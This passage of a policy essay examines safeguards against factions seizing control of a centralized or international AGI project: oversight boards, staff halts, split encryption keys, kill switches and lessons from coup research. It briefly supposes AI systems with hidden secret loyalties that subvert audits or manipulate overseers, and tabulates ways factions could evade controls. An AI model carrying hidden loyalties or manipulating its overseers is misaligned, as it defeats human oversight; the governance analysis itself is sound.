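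The main difficulty is that audits are less reliable when only one project exists. Outsiders would know less than the project about how to hide or detect secret loyalties, and an AI that helped with an internal audit might itself be secretly loyal to someone. If several projects had similar abilities, one project's AI could check another's. Two teams that use the same model lack that protection because both could miss the same fault.

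A faction in charge of security could also refuse clearance to an unfriendly auditor by arguing that he might leak secrets, and that concern would sometimes be justified. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards, but argues that some need other people's consent to change. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. This protection is weaker if the government owns the supplier, which is a good reason to prefer private contractors. Forethought also argues that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards could prevent a good share of attempts.

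### A board that can stop the work

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) focuses mainly on technical safety in a project run by the American government. She expects such a project to have an advantage over competing companies, because it could set one standard for when to pause without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it. Factional rivalry could remove that advantage. She sets aside the concentration of power, but many of her rules would also restrain factions.

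The most important rule would create a board of civilian technical experts whose decisions bind the project under an act of Congress. Developers would need the board's approval before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it wider permissions. Each time, a supermajority of the board would have to accept the developers' safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the next step is safe.

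The voting rule could matter a great deal. In *AI 2027*, the 6–4 vote to slow down would have gone the other way if two members had switched sides. If a board of ten needed a two-thirds majority to continue, four members could stop the project by voting no.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants any member of the technical staff to be able to halt a training run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord. The request would go to one designated person, who would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people.

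She proposes the rules in the table below. The ways around them are possibilities that follow from the earlier cases, not necessarily her predictions.

| Rule | Behaviour it restrains | How a faction might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority vote before each new stage | Haste | Get allies appointed to the board, or describe a new stage as part of the last one |
| Halt at the request of any technical worker | Haste | Halt a rival's work before a budget meeting, or punish people who ask for halts |
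| Reports at regular intervals, after large increases in computing power and when listed abilities appear | Secrecy | Avoid the test that would reveal the ability |
| Specialised internal audit unit | Skipped checks | Deny it experts or records |
| Separate team that only estimates risk | Skipped checks | Withhold data, or press for a lower estimate |
| Dissent channel, with a stand-in to keep the critic anonymous | Secrecy | Work out who complained and retaliate |

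A separate risk team is harder for a project leader to influence, but it is also one more group with a budget to defend. In 1983 the National Research Council advised American agencies to distinguish between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it. It did not recommend separate staff for the two tasks, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers full separation and suggests weekly meetings to keep them in touch.

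For appointments, she points to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. If such a board needed a two-thirds vote to approve a step, three members of the same party could not approve it alone. But members of different parties can belong to the same faction if they all owe their careers to one president.

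### Votes and keys among countries

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project. The ban would partly guard against haste, because a project with no competitor could pause for a few months at a critical time.

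The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to carry any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whose interests it may serve, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block them. The draft treaty in the appendix includes only the first requirement. Under that wording, the other eight founders, who would together hold 15% of the shares, could not block a decision that the United States and enough later members supported. The draft also sets aside 23% of the shares for later members and companies, and gives companies no vote. If companies bought all of these shares and the treaty counted only voting shares, the American share of the votes would rise to 67.5%, enough to pass major decisions alone.

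The plan also gives the partners some physical control. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. A technique such as Shamir's secret sharing can divide a key so that, for example, any six of nine holders can rebuild it but any five learn nothing about it. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could disable the project's data centres.

These protections would be weakest while the model was running, because the computers would need the model in usable form. Half of the computers would be in the United States, where the government could seize them. The partners could respond to a seizure by using the switches, but a partner could also threaten to use them just to win a concession. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept such switches. It offers a milder version, suggested by Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips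 and can destroy only its own.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents the partners' narrow role as an advantage, because bureaucracy would be less likely to slow the project down if the United States ran it from day to day. But partners would then have little say over the everyday decisions in which an American faction might skip a test. After first writing the plan, its author became more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

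### How dictators lose power

Political scientists have far more evidence about dictators than anyone has about AI projects, and it shows that insiders force out dictators much more often than popular uprisings do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and he could establish what happened to 303 of them. Regime insiders removed 205 (68%), popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The count leaves out leaders who died naturally or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession, so it doesn't mean that insiders overthrow two-thirds of all dictators.

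Svolik's explanation is that in a dictatorship, no independent authority can enforce an agreement between the ruler and his allies, and either side may turn to violence. The ruler is tempted to take power from his allies, who can deter him only by threatening to remove him. Because they can't be sure a rebellion would succeed, they may let a small power grab pass. After several of these, he may be too strong to remove.

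Committees and formal rules can help, because regular meetings show allies what the ruler is doing and prevent false alarms. But Svolik finds that they work only if the allies can still punish him. China's rules on collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but not Mao or Deng Xiaoping, who had much larger followings. China abolished its two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, under Xi Jinping, which fits Svolik's explanation.

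By this reasoning, the shared logs in *AI 2027* might reveal a power grab, but members would also need a way to stop it. Split keys and control over chips would give them one, as long as the leader still needed their consent.

Anne Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020) helps to explain when rulers accept limits, using evidence from 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010. It covers constitutional rules on term limits and succession, and whether rulers gave colleagues lasting posts such as vice-president or defence minister. Rulers who started out weak were more likely to accept such limits because they needed the support of powerful colleagues. The posts then gave those colleagues resources of their own, which made the limits harder to undo. This is a reason to write a project's rules, including those on who replaces its leader, at its founding, before anyone is strong enough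 to refuse them. The effect of such rules is hard to measure, however, because the rulers who accepted them already differed from those who did not.

### Counterbalancing

A ruler who counterbalances goes further than dividing permission and creates a presidential guard, militia or secret police force that can fight the army. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested this strategy using data on many countries' security forces over time and sixteen case studies. Coups against rulers who counterbalanced were less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers had a motive to resist, and less because the plot was hard to coordinate. Officers in a presidential guard, for example, can expect a new regime to demote them or disband their force.

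Counterbalancing did not make coup attempts less common. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports that the risk of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new security force. The new force may have provoked the army, or the ruler may have created it because he already expected a coup. De Bruin says her evidence can't show which. New militias and intelligence services were associated with more attempts, while presidential guards and militarised police showed no statistically significant link. Counterbalancing also made coup attempts more likely to turn into civil wars.

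Other researchers are less convinced that counterbalancing prevents coups. A book note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) calls for tests with other measures of counterbalancing, and its writer's own research left him unimpressed with the strategy. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation, finds that plotters are more likely to act when they expect to succeed. If so, making success less likely should deter some of them. Both findings could be right if creating a new force angers the army enough to cancel the deterrent effect.

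Sheena Greitens describes a further drawback of divided security services in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), which compares Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines under authoritarian rule. Rulers who fear a coup tend to split their security services and recruit from a narrow group. The rival agencies share little intelligence, so they are worse at identifying real opponents and use more violence against everyone else. In Taiwan, violence fell after the government unified its security services in the 1950s. Three countries are a small sample, but rival safety teams that hid test results from one another would have a similar problem.

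Much of this evidence applies poorly to an AI project. A presidential guard can shoot back at plotters, whereas auditors can resist only if the plotters need their signature or key. A military coup also soon becomes visible, while a secret loyalty might stay hidden for years. De Bruin's findings apply best to Forethought's recommendation that several independent projects supply military AI, so that no single supplier could carry out a coup. Having several suppliers would probably make a coup less likely to succeed, but if someone tried anyway, the country's AI systems could end up fighting each other.

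Svolik's and Meng's findings about sharing power probably apply to an AI project better than findings about armed forces do, because the project's leaders would also depend on colleagues who could withdraw their support, at least until AI replaced those colleagues.

### Conditions for the rules to last

The proposals barely cover people who lose a dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse protects staff who report dangers, but a department head outvoted by the board also needs to know that he will keep his job and might win next time. Los Alamos could accept losing a warhead contract because it expected another, but someone who lost a dispute inside a monopoly would have nowhere else to go. Fixed terms of office would help. So would Hastings-Woodhouse's suggestion that each approach to alignment have its own team, if the losing teams kept some of their budget.

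Rules must also stop a faction from blocking bad news that embarrasses it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system in an AI project would send each warning to the board, the auditors and the risk team at the same time, so none of them could quietly hold it back.

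The arbiter has to follow the rules too. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president halt a training run alone, but would let only the board resume it. An impatient president could then do little harm with this power, whereas Marshal Nedelin was free to keep people working on a fuelled missile. The rule would still depend on Congress and the courts being willing to defend the board against the president who appointed its members.

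Finally, somebody outside the project must be able to check what its members say. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that this would be fairly easy, because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keep logs of experiments, and inspectors could be given read-only access to these records. Under AI Futures Project's later plan, described in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies while other countries verified what those companies were doing. Foreign inspectors would be independent of any faction in Washington. However, they might steal secrets, and a faction with something to hide would cite that risk when objecting to inspections.
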